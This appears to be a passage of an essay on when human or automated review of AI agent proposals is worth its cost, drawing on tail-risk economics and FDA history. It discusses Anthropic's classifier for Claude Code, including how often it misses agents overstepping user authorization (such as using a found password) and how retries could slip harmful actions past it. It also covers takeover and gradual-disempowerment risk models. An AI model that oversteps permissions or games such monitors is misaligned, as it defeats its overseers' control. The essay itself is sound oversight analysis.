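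Nordhaus's most useful point for AI review is that the theorem contains no policies. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do should not affect society's decision, because it would be the same under every policy. In *Author Reply to Reader Comment* (Tol, 2010), Richard Tol similarly calls the theorem incomplete because it leaves out the cost of reducing emissions. He thinks the theorem is a good reason to be careful with estimates of climate damage but supports few conclusions about policy without that cost. In AI review, the corresponding losses include the benefits of good proposals that a reviewer wrongly vetoes.

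A veto is worth only the loss it prevents, which can be finite even if the total expected loss is infinite. Suppose alpha is 0.7 and losses have no cap, but larger harms are harder to recognize. A reviewer catches every loss of 1, 10% of losses of 100 and 1% of losses of 10,000, with a catch rate inversely proportional to the square root of the loss. The total expected loss is infinite, but the expected loss this reviewer prevents is only 3.5 per harmful proposal. An infinite expected loss therefore makes review infinitely valuable only if the catch rate does not fall too quickly as losses grow.

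Pindyck shows that the effect of a fat tail depends heavily on where the harm stops growing. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed forecast of global warming that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. Consumption falls as temperature rises, and relative risk aversion (η) is 2. Without a limit on the value of extra consumption, its expected value is 13 under the thin-tailed forecast and infinite under the fat-tailed one. Under his formulas, if that value stops rising at 5°C of warming, the expected value is 10.4 under the thin-tailed forecast and 7.9 under the fat-tailed one. If it stops rising at 20°C, the figures are 13 and 20.8. A fat tail can justify spending less on prevention than a thin one because, once there is a limit, moderately bad outcomes matter as well as extreme ones.

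He also warns against assessing catastrophes one at a time. If there were twelve, and society would pay 10% of its income to avoid each of them alone, avoiding all twelve would cost 120% of its income. Similarly, an AI developer with a long list of possible disasters can't give each one the budget that would be justified if it were the only one.

### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman had already replied to the first version of Nordhaus's critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009). He agreed that anyone can remove the infinity by capping losses, cutting off the tail or choosing another utility function. But the answer is then very sensitive to how they do it, which he regards as the real problem. He wants economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to try many assumptions about extreme outcomes, rely on conclusions that hold under all of them, and admit when none do.

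Nordhaus had also suggested that society could learn about the danger and change course. Weitzman answered that this may take too long, since about a fifth of the carbon dioxide that people add to the atmosphere remains after 1,000 years. This part of his argument depends on irreversibility as well as heavy tails.

The two also disagree about who has to prove what. Weitzman thinks that analysts who assume thin tails should justify the assumption, because being wrong about it could do so much harm. If a policy maker finds two experts equally credible but only one predicts a fat tail, he argues that policy should lean towards that expert. The table of caps shows why, since with a cap of a million the expected loss is 3 if alpha is 1.5 and 208 if it is 0.7. Someone who thinks these exponents equally likely should expect a loss of about 105, which is half the higher figure but 35 times the lower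 one.

*The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), the published version of Nordhaus's critique, concludes that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Neither economist, then, thinks that a fat tail alone determines whether the analysis applies, or that analysts can safely ignore one.

Weitzman's argument about the two experts is persuasive when both are credible. But the same averaging would also favor an expert with almost no credibility who predicted a large enough disaster. Philosophers have examined a more extreme form of this problem.

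### Pascal's mugging

In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, based on an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice its value the next day. Pascal refuses because the mugger will probably not keep his word. The mugger argues that as long as there is some chance he will, a large enough reward makes the deal worthwhile. He eventually promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

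A reviewer who maximizes expected value can be manipulated in the same way. Someone trying to stop a proposal can describe an ever larger disaster, and an agent trying to get it approved can promise an ever larger benefit.

One answer is that bigger claims deserve less belief. Suppose the reviewer's confidence that a threatened loss of size *x* is real falls as *x*^(−alpha). The expected loss from the threat is then proportional to *x*^(1 − alpha), so exaggerating makes the threat less worrying if alpha is above 1 and more worrying if alpha is below 1. The table of caps has the same boundary, but no rule of probability ensures that a reasonable person's alpha is above 1.

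*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty extends beyond expected value. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and almost certainly dies that night.

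There are only three ways to respond:

- *Timidity*: at some point, a slightly lower probability is not worth accepting for any increase in the payoff, however large.
- *Recklessness*: it is right to give up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one.
- *Non-transitivity*: each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

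Beckstead and Thomas note that the paradox also applies to losses. A 99.9% chance of losing $100 seems worse than a certain loss of $10, losing $1,000 with a probability 0.1% smaller seems worse again, and so on. If every step makes things worse and "worse" is transitive, a reviewer should accept a certain loss of $10 to avoid an almost impossible loss of an unimaginable amount. The argument works equally well starting from a certain loss of $10 million.

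Someone who maximizes expected value will be timid if value has a limit, because a bigger payoff eventually adds almost nothing, and reckless if it doesn't. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is a limit on how bad things can be, since another year of suffering seems just as bad however many years of it have already happened. A limit is much more natural for a company's financial losses, because the company can't lose more than everything it has.

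Bradley Monton, in a 2019 paper, argues for treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. In his version of the mugging, a stranger tells you that torturing a baby will prevent suffering in a distant galaxy. If the stranger names enough victims, someone who maximizes expected value may have to do it. Monton thinks a rule with such results can't be right, and that people who follow it will needlessly ruin themselves pursuing rewards they will almost certainly never receive.

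This is a form of timidity, and it means that a disaster can justify a large sacrifice if its probability is just above the threshold but no sacrifice if it is just below. Small risks can also add up. Suppose a reviewer ignores any risk below one in a million, and an agent makes 10 million proposals that each carry a risk of one in 2 million. The reviewer would approve them all, even though the chance of at least one disaster is 99.3%. Monton's rule is therefore safer if the reviewer applies it to the total risk from a policy of approving such proposals instead of to each proposal.

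Hayden Wilkinson takes the opposite side in his 2022 paper *In Defence of Fanaticism*. By *fanaticism* he means nearly the same thing as recklessness. He does not find its conclusions attractive, but argues that rejecting them is worse. His first argument resembles the devil's exchanges. If a slightly smaller chance of a far greater benefit is always worth taking, and "better" is transitive, fanaticism follows. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must give up one of these principles, and must also either judge structurally identical pairs of gambles differently or let tiny differences in probability outweigh enormous differences in value.

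Wilkinson also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to know how much good or bad exists far away, or existed in the distant past, before deciding what to do today, even though nobody can now affect it. Worse, they may choose the safe option while knowing that they would prefer the gamble whatever they learned about those remote events. Beckstead and Thomas likewise count dependence on remote events against timidity. But they think recklessness has serious problems too, because it conflicts with plausible principles for comparing gambles and gives any chance of an infinite payoff priority over every finite one.

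### Tarsney's alternative

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) tries to keep most of the ordinary recommendations of expected value but not those about tiny probabilities. He starts from *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. Almost everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is irrational.

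By itself, this principle rarely determines which option to choose. Suppose approving a proposal would gain $20 but carries one chance in 100,000 of losing $10 million instead. The expected loss is $100, so a veto has the higher expected value. But neither option dominates, since approval is more likely to gain $20 and a veto is more likely to avoid the $10 million loss.

Tarsney then adds *background uncertainty*, uncertainty about everything of value that the decision doesn't affect. Each option is judged by the final total, which is its own payoff plus this unknown background. If the background varies by millions of dollars, the $20 makes almost no difference to the chance of reaching any particular total. The risk of losing $10 million also makes little difference, but it can outweigh the $20 at every total, in which case the veto dominates.

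The calculation is simple if the chance that the background differs from its average by more than *x* is exp(−*x*/*b*), equally often in either direction. For a gain *g* and a probability *q* of losing *L* instead, a veto dominates approval if

*q* × (1 − exp(−(*L* + *g*)/*b*)) ≥ 1 − exp(−*g*/*b*)

In the example, this holds if *b* is at least about $2 million. Suppose instead that the expected loss is still $100 but comes from a 1 in 10^20 chance of losing $10^22. For the veto to dominate, *b* would then have to be about $2 × 10^21, or 10^15 times as much. With any realistic background, neither option dominates, so a reviewer may approve the proposal even though its expected value is negative.

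Tarsney proves more generally that the option with the higher expected value becomes dominant with enough background uncertainty, and that more uncertainty is needed when the option's advantage comes from smaller chances of more extreme results. This lets him distinguish ordinary risks from muggings without setting a probability threshold.

The argument works only if the background has fairly heavy tails. However wide a bell curve is, its tails fall so quickly that the $20 would eventually matter more than the risk of disaster. The background must also be independent of the choice. Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the world faces enough uncertainty, but an owner who cares only about one small company may not. His theory also makes the right choice depend on uncertainty about things the choice can't affect, which resembles what Wilkinson objects to. Tarsney admits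 that this seems implausible at first but defends it.

### When the dispute matters

A reviewer can avoid most of this dispute for many of the losses an AI agent could cause. In the example with a $10 million loss, the loss has a definite limit, and the veto is right on expected value as long as the risk is above one in 500,000. The estimate of one in 100,000 could be nearly five times too high without changing the decision.

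Ignoring such probabilities would also be hard to defend, because the risks add up over many proposals. If an AI developer's customers approve 10 million proposals with this risk, the developer should expect about 100 disasters. If the disasters are independent, its average loss per proposal will probably be close to the expected value. Weitzman excludes from his own argument cases where a danger threatens only a small part of what a person or society has, because the possible loss is then naturally limited.

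In practice, a reviewer who can't tell a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a million doesn't know whether a veto is worthwhile. If the owner doesn't know the largest possible loss either, it may be better to cap that loss by restricting the agent's permissions than to estimate it.

Losses without a clear limit are different. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among the few dangers he considers comparable to catastrophic climate change, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" among possible tail events. If a proposal could contribute to human extinction, the value of a veto may depend on how many people would live in the future if humanity survived. Tarsney cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10^52 lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, a veto that reduced the risk of extinction by one in 10^20 would save 10^30 lives on average.

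Whether a reviewer should act on that number depends on how one resolves the dispute about bounded value, negligible probabilities and background uncertainty. But much of that dispute concerns the tiny probability rather than extinction. If the risk were one in 100,000, a veto would save on average about 80,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, without counting future generations. At one in 10^20, it would save on average less than a billionth of a life among people alive today, so nearly all of its value would come from possible future people.

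## The objection that refusals destroy value too

Even if an owner knows exactly how much harm an agent might do, every veto also gives up whatever good the proposal would have done. In the worked example, each harmless proposal was worth only $20, so a reviewer could veto many by mistake without much effect on the total, but many proposals are worth far more.

### When a veto is worthwhile

Suppose a proposal gains *B* if it is harmless and loses *L* if it is harmful, and the probability of harm is *p*. Approving it is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, and vetoing it is worth nothing. The reviewer should therefore veto it if

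*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

With a benefit of $20 and a loss of $10 million, the threshold is about two in a million. At that probability, a reviewer stops about 500,000 harmless proposals for every disaster prevented and still breaks even, because 500,000 lost benefits of $20 add up to $10 million.

In the worked example, one proposal in 100,000 causes the $10 million loss, and that rate is five times the threshold for a veto. A reviewer who knows only which agent made a proposal should therefore veto it. To approve it, the reviewer needs evidence that it is at most one-fifth as likely to cause the loss as the agent's average proposal.

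Suppose the reviewer's only evidence is a warning sign, such as a command that touches a production server, and that this sign accompanies 90% of disasters and 10% of harmless proposals. The reviewer should veto the proposals with the sign and approve the rest. This leads to about 10,000 vetoes a year, and the chance that any one of them stops a disaster is roughly one in 11,000. Together, the vetoes prevent $9 million of expected loss and give up $200,000 of gains. If the sign accompanied only half the disasters, even the proposals without it would be too dangerous to approve, and the owner should switch the agent off.

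This makes it hard to defend a reviewer's 97% approval rate by pointing to catastrophes. Unless warning signs separate disasters from other proposals very reliably, a reviewer who takes catastrophe seriously should veto often, and nearly all of those vetoes will be wrong. To approve 97% of proposals and still stop 90% of disasters, the reviewer needs a sign that is about 30 times as common among disasters as among other proposals. In the earlier bell-curve example, where harmful proposals looked two standard deviations more dangerous than harmless ones, a reviewer who vetoed 3% of the harmless proposals would catch only 55% of the harmful ones. Rare vetoes could come from a reviewer who recognizes danger very precisely or from one who no longer reads the proposals.

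They can also mean that the proposals are valuable. If a harmless proposal is worth $2,000 instead of $20, the threshold rises to about two in 10,000, and the agent's average proposal is well below it. The bell-curve reviewer should then veto only 0.6% of harmless proposals instead of 42%, even though this lets through 69% of the harmful ones instead of 4%.

### A classifier with two settings

Anthropic has measured this trade-off in its automated check for Claude Code. In March 2026, it reported how often the check blocked harmless actions and how often it missed dangerous ones.

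The check has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured wrong blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on the 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized, for example by using a password it happened to find.

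Adding the second stage to the first cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage reversed about 95% of the wrong blocks and 11% of the correct ones. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

The next table applies both settings to the worked example, with its 99,900 harmless proposals and $10,099,000 of harm. The calculation assumes that each setting misses the same share of the harm as it does of overeager actions, and that a wrong veto destroys a proposal's whole benefit.

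| | First stage alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless proposals vetoed | 8,492 | 400 |
| Harm that gets through | $0.67 million | $1.72 million |
| Gains lost at $20 per proposal | $0.17 million | $0.01 million |
| Total cost at $20 | $0.84 million | $1.72 million |
| Gains lost at $2,000 per proposal | $17.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Total cost at $2,000 | $17.6 million | $2.5 million |

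If a harmless proposal is worth $20, the stricter setting is better by about $0.9 million a year. If it is worth $2,000, the stricter setting's wrong vetoes cost $17 million, more than all the harm the agent could do, so the owner would be better off with no review. The two settings are equally good when a harmless proposal is worth about $130.

The miss rates are much less certain than the rates of wrong blocks. A 17% miss rate means that about nine of the 52 actions were missed, and with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also leave out any overstepping that nobody noticed.

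Anthropic's account of the misses suggests that the trade-off would be hard to avoid. In most of the cases it examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Another version it tried, which saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages, missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

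Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission prompts, but arguably worse for people who carefully review every action. The testers' results suggest that few people may review that carefully.

### Thalidomide

Drug regulators have faced the same trade-off for decades, and their best-known veto was very valuable. In 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hired Frances Kelsey as one of a handful of medical officers who reviewed applications to sell new drugs. One of her first applications was for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, she refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate, despite constant pressure from the company. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes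 an executive's calls, letters and visits, and an application that relied on anecdotal testimony instead of clinical data.

About a year later, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, estimates that more than 10,000 children were affected, in a period when companies sold the drug in 46 countries. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* estimates that there were 17 affected births in the United States. Some of the American mothers had obtained the drug abroad, and others had got it from their doctors. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that doctors had been sent millions of pills for "so-called clinical trials". Kelsey's veto blocked sales but could not stop this distribution, which the law at the time barely regulated.

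Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide would have justified a reviewer's salary many times over, even if the reviewer had done nothing else for years. But she did not know that the drug caused birth defects. Vargesson writes that she was worried by reports of nerve damage in patients and by the drug's possible effects in pregnancy. She refused because the company hadn't shown that the drug was safe, and a reviewer who applies that standard consistently will also delay good drugs whose makers have equally poor evidence. Any estimate of the standard's value has to include the benefits lost to those delays as well as the harm prevented by refusing thalidomide.

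### The drugs that never arrived

The scandal helped to pass a stricter law in 1962. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the law required them to show that it also worked. It also removed the deadline for the FDA's decision and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the 1962 law harmed patients. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to the years before it, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law.

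A model with only 15 yearly observations is weak evidence by itself, and companies might have become more cautious after thalidomide even without the law. Peltzman's comparison with Britain helps answer these doubts. Britain had sold thalidomide and suffered the consequences, yet the number of new American drugs fell from 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61 to 0.52 times in 1966–71.

He then estimated the value of the missing drugs from demand, as the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. A year's new drugs were worth $491 million before the law and $82 million after it, if their benefits lasted indefinitely. The loss was about $400 million for each year's drugs, or $330 million if the benefits lasted 15 years. The law also reduced the money patients wasted on drugs that did not work. On pessimistic assumptions about the old drugs, this saved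 $139 million, but only $56 million if doctors gradually stopped prescribing the useless ones. Peltzman concluded that the law's net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

Fewer new drugs could still have been a good result if the law had mainly kept out bad ones. Peltzman found little sign of this. If many of the older drugs had been useless, for example, demand for them should have fallen as doctors gained experience, but on average it hardly did. He thought a fixed limit on the number of new drugs would have produced much the same data. If he is right, the law's additional vetoes hardly distinguished good drugs from bad ones.

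Regulators refused few of the missing drugs. Meeting the new requirements cost so much that companies developed fewer drugs. Deterrence can therefore prevent good proposals as well as harmful ones.

Peltzman calls his analysis "inadequate when applied to unusually harmful or beneficial drugs", which is an important limitation here. He treats the law's effects on safety in a separate study, which he says makes the law look even worse. Measuring value by demand would have failed badly for thalidomide, which was one of the world's best-selling drugs before anyone knew what it did. The paper therefore shows how much value strict review can destroy in ordinary cases, but it does not rule out that the law prevented another thalidomide.

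Kelsey's veto is no evidence that it did, however, because she used the powers of the older law. In an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the first disaster, and that it caused a greater one by keeping good drugs from patients. They are probably right that requiring proof that drugs work would not have stopped thalidomide, since it was an effective sedative. They seem less right about the law as a whole, because it also controlled drug testing, which was how millions of the pills had reached American doctors.

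Reviewers may also have their own reasons to refuse too often. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), from the free-market organization FEE, argues that newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug approval, while those who die waiting for a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". Someone reviewing a coding agent may instead have an incentive to approve too often, because a wrong veto interrupts their own work immediately, while the disaster they should fear will probably never happen to them.

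### Different standards for different risks

In drug trials, regulators usually allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what figure would do patients the least harm. They used data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from approving an ineffective drug with side effects and from rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, the best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard is slightly too lenient.

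In a trial with the usual 80% chance of recognizing an effective drug, one effective drug in five fails. If regulators accepted a 25% chance of approving a useless drug in the same trial, fewer than 2% of effective drugs would fail. For somebody dying of pancreatic cancer, accepting more useless drugs in order to miss fewer effective ones could easily be a good trade.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version, gives intermediate figures for other serious conditions, including 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. It also notes that medicine took its usual standards from manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product matters much less. The calculation depends on how many people the decision will affect, and it counts patients who receive an ineffective drug either during the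 trial or afterwards.

These figures don't cover a drug like thalidomide, because a bad drug in the model is one that does not work. But the general result follows from the veto threshold and applies equally to AI agents. A single level of strictness for everything an agent does will be too high for some proposals and too low for others. An owner could use only the first stage of Anthropic's check for deletions, where a wrong veto usually does little harm, and the full pipeline for work where an interruption does more harm.

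### Heavy-tailed benefits

The argument for rare vetoes assumes that a few proposals cause most of the harm, but a few may also produce most of the good. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" because they improved health and changed the course of the whole economy. If a regulator had delayed the vaccines for a year, the harm might have outweighed the benefits of many correct refusals.

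The formula for the worst cases also applies to the best ones. If the benefits of harmless proposals follow a power law with an exponent of 1.1, the best 0.4% of them account for about 61% of the total benefit. The full pipeline wrongly vetoes 0.4% of harmless proposals. If those were all the best ones, the owner of the agent in the worked example would lose $1.2 million a year instead of $8,000. With an exponent of 3, the loss would be about $50,000.

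If wrong vetoes are random, on the other hand, they destroy only 0.4% of the benefits on average, however heavy the tail. They probably aren't entirely random, because an unusually valuable proposal is likely to involve important systems or an unfamiliar method, which can also make a reviewer suspect danger.

A small chance of a very large benefit can also change whether a single proposal should be vetoed. If a proposal worth $20 also has one chance in 10,000 of gaining $10 million, its expected benefit is about $1,020, and the veto threshold rises from two in a million to about one in 10,000. A reviewer who considers unlikely disasters but ignores unlikely successes will veto too many proposals. However, unlikely successes are as hard to estimate as unlikely disasters, and as easy to exaggerate.

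Nobody seems to have measured whether the harmful or the beneficial tail is heavier for AI agents. For a coding agent it is probably the harmful one, since a single command can destroy years of work but can rarely produce anything of similar value. For an agent that proposes scientific experiments, the beneficial tail could easily be heavier, because one good experiment can be worth more than thousands of others and a failed one may waste only some materials.

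Mulligan adds that people who can't get an approved treatment may turn to unsafe or useless substitutes outside the FDA's control, and he argues that a full accounting of the harm from refusals has to include them. Employees might similarly respond to a strict reviewer by running an agent on a personal account that nobody reviews.

### When delay is irreversible

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. If somebody delays an oil project for five years, the oil will never be available when it otherwise would have been. A veto is irreversible in this sense too, although a defender of review might argue that it can be reversed and a disaster cannot.

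Since this is true of every decision, Sunstein looks for narrower meanings of irreversibility. One is the economists' idea of keeping options open, which justifies paying extra for flexibility. The other concerns losses that differ in kind from anything that might replace them, such as the extinction of a species. He thinks the second meaning helps people think about a loss but doesn't settle what they should do about it. It gives no special support to refusal in medicine, because a death from a side effect and a death from waiting are the same kind of loss.

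Keeping options open can also mean acting now instead of waiting. With climate change, people who want to "wait and learn" hope to avoid spending money they can't recover, but greenhouse gases accumulate in the meantime. Sunstein suggests that the way to preserve flexibility may be to "act, then learn". The OECD chapter on quasi-option value likewise finds two irreversibilities, the cost of acting and the warming, and says the analysis has to include both.

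An agent's proposals can have the same structure. Suppose an agent proposes to copy data worth $30,000 from a failing disk to an outside service. There is a 1% chance that the copy will expose the data, which would cost $50,000, and a 5% chance that the disk will fail before a reviewer looks at the proposal again. Neither loss can be undone. The expected loss is $500 from approving the copy and $1,500 from delaying it, so the reviewer should approve, even though only approval could cause a disaster that somebody would blame on the agent.

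Sunstein's earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* therefore qualifies its case for special precautions against irreversible harm, because sometimes every option risks such harm. His *Paralyzing Principle* goes further and argues that taking precautions against every risk would mean forbidding every step, "including no step at all". A reviewer who vetoes anything that might be irreversible would face this problem with the failing disk.

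Delay is also hard to justify when nobody learns anything from it. Mulligan notes that companies need FDA approval to sell a generic copy of an existing drug in the United States, and that the median wait in 2015 was 42 months. By then doctors and patients had years of experience with the original, so there was little left to learn about whether the drug worked. The wait kept prices high, since an FDA analysis he cites found that generics sold for 6% less than the brand when there was one generic version and 48% less when there were two.

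### Refusing for now

A refused benefit is often still available later, as thalidomide was. *Repurposing medicinal compounds for blood cancer treatment* describes how researchers found that the drug helps patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2006. Doctors also prescribe it for complications of leprosy. Patients now take it under a program that checks that they are not pregnant, so the regulator approved a safer version of the proposal that Kelsey had refused. The safeguards do not always work, and Vargesson reports that in Brazil, where patients sometimes share the medicine, children have again been born with the same injuries.

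Kelsey's refusal was also closer to a request for revision than to a final answer. The company kept sending material and she kept asking for reliable evidence. This kind of veto gives up only the cost of the delay, so its threshold comes from Bernanke's rule. If asking for more evidence costs *D* and always reveals whether a proposal is harmful, it is better than approving if

*p* > *D* / *L*

and better than a final refusal if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *D*. For a proposal worth $2,000, with a possible loss of $10 million and a delay that costs $10, the reviewer should ask whenever the probability of harm is between one in a million and 99.5%. A final refusal makes sense only if harm is almost certain.

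Real inquiries are less reliable. If asking reveals only half of the harmful proposals, the reviewer should ask when the probability of harm is between about two in a million and four in 10,000, and refuse outright above that. Most of the proposals that worry a reviewer might still fall within this range, so it matters a great deal whether the reviewer can ask questions as well as approve or refuse.

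Retries can also make the stricter setting of Anthropic's classifier worthwhile. That setting was far too expensive when each wrong veto destroyed a proposal's full $2,000 benefit. If the agent usually finds another way to do the work, and so recovers more than about 94% of the benefit, a wrong veto costs less than $130 and the stricter setting is better again. But the interruptions can still be frequent. If each harmless action has the same chance of being blocked, an agent doing only harmless work would reach Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks in a session after about 235 actions with the first stage alone, compared with 5,000 under the full pipeline.

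Letting the agent try again also gives harmful proposals another chance to be approved. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and its decisions are independent, an agent that tries the same harmful action up to three times has a 43% chance of getting it through. The true chance is probably closer to 17%, because a classifier that blocks a harmful action once is likely to block it again. Anthropic also instructs the agent not to work around a block. A request for revision therefore preserves most of a good proposal's value only if the reviewer judges the revised version as strictly as the first.

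## The objection that great harm may not sit in one proposal

The accounting so far values each proposal separately and adds up the results. That works if each harm comes from a single proposal, because a reviewer can then prevent it with one veto. But harm can also build up over many proposals that each look reasonable.

Suppose an agent keeps proposing to connect itself to another of a company's systems. Each connection saves $20 a year but has a one in 10,000 chance each year of letting in an intruder, who can then reach every connected system and do $1,000 of damage in each. With *n* connections, the expected loss is *n*/10,000 × *n* × $1,000, or *n*²/10 dollars a year. The first connection adds only 10 cents of expected loss, so the reviewer approves it. If the reviewer assumes that every later connection also adds 10 cents, the company could end up with 1,000 connections that save $20,000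 a year but carry an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

None of those approvals was a large mistake. Vetoing the last one, which did the most harm, would have saved the company only $180. The reviewer should have stopped at 100 connections, when the next one would have added slightly more than $20 of expected loss. Vetoes can prevent this kind of harm, but only if the reviewer knows how many connections already exist and how the danger grows with their number. If the danger becomes visible only after a break-in, the reviewer cannot know when to stop.

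### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. In such a situation, only the system's average behavior over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it matters. He divides alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, into this low-stakes part and "handling catastrophes", and the argument for rare vetoes belongs to the second part.

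Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome if the system behaves well afterwards, and let *k* be the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the latest data. The goal is for the system's total shortfall relative to an aligned system to grow no faster than ρ*k*√*T* over *T* decisions. The limit on the average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρ*k*/√*T*, so it shrinks as *T* grows. Ignoring constants, if ρ is $100 and *k* is 10, the limit is $1 per decision after a million decisions and 10 cents after 100 million. If ρ is $10 million instead, the limit after a million decisions is $100,000 per decision, which is too high to be useful.

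When stakes are low, a single veto prevents little harm, and retraining prevents most of it. Christiano still thinks such a world could be very dangerous. He imagines one with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the situation can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". Retraining corrects only the mistakes that people recognize. If each proposal causes a $100 loss that takes five years to show, an agent that makes 100,000 proposals a year will make 500,000 proposals and cause $50 million in losses before anyone can correct it.

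In Christiano's example, a reviewer could read every proposal carefully and still find nothing to refuse, whereas Anthropic's testers failed by approving commands that were clearly dangerous. A later commenter on the post thinks existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem, but does not describe the evidence.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a similar distinction for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or irreversible decline. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. For example, a superintelligent system might take over the resources people need to survive, becoming harder to stop with each gain. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

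On the accumulative path, many different AI systems each disturb one part of society. The disturbances spread to connected parts and reinforce each other, and society becomes less able to correct itself. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and job losses have already damaged trust and the economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation feeds riots, governments fail to coordinate and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

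Vetoing the cyberattack would prevent that trigger but leave society just as fragile. Suppose 100 disruptions each reduce the largest shock society can absorb by 1%, which adds up to a 63% reduction. If the sizes of shocks follow a power law with an exponent of 1.1, each disruption raises the chance that a given shock causes a collapse by only about 1% relative to before, but all 100 together triple it. A reviewer would have little reason to veto any one of them.

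Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a disruption can reach everyone, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of what it disrupted recovered.

She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects, and argues that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She recommends central control of advanced AI development for decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of agencies that watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. But she acknowledges that researchers still have to work out which early signs would show that a threshold is near.

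### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slower loss of control that needs no final trigger. As Jedlička summarizes their argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI systems replace people in work and economic decisions, AI-generated content changes how culture develops, and governments run increasingly by AI lose their democratic mechanisms. These changes reinforce each other until institutions no longer serve human interests and people cannot reverse the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent or defining event. It therefore places much of the risk management downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs.

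Competition makes this especially difficult for a reviewer. Suppose 1,000 firms can each gain $100,000 by handing a task to an AI system, and each handover costs society $150,000 in lost human influence, spread evenly over the firms. A firm bears only $150 of the harm from its own handover, so even a reviewer who understands the total harm has good reason to approve. If all the reviewers approve, the firms together lose a net $50 million. A tax or a common rule could change the reviewers' incentives in a way that a veto inside one firm could not.

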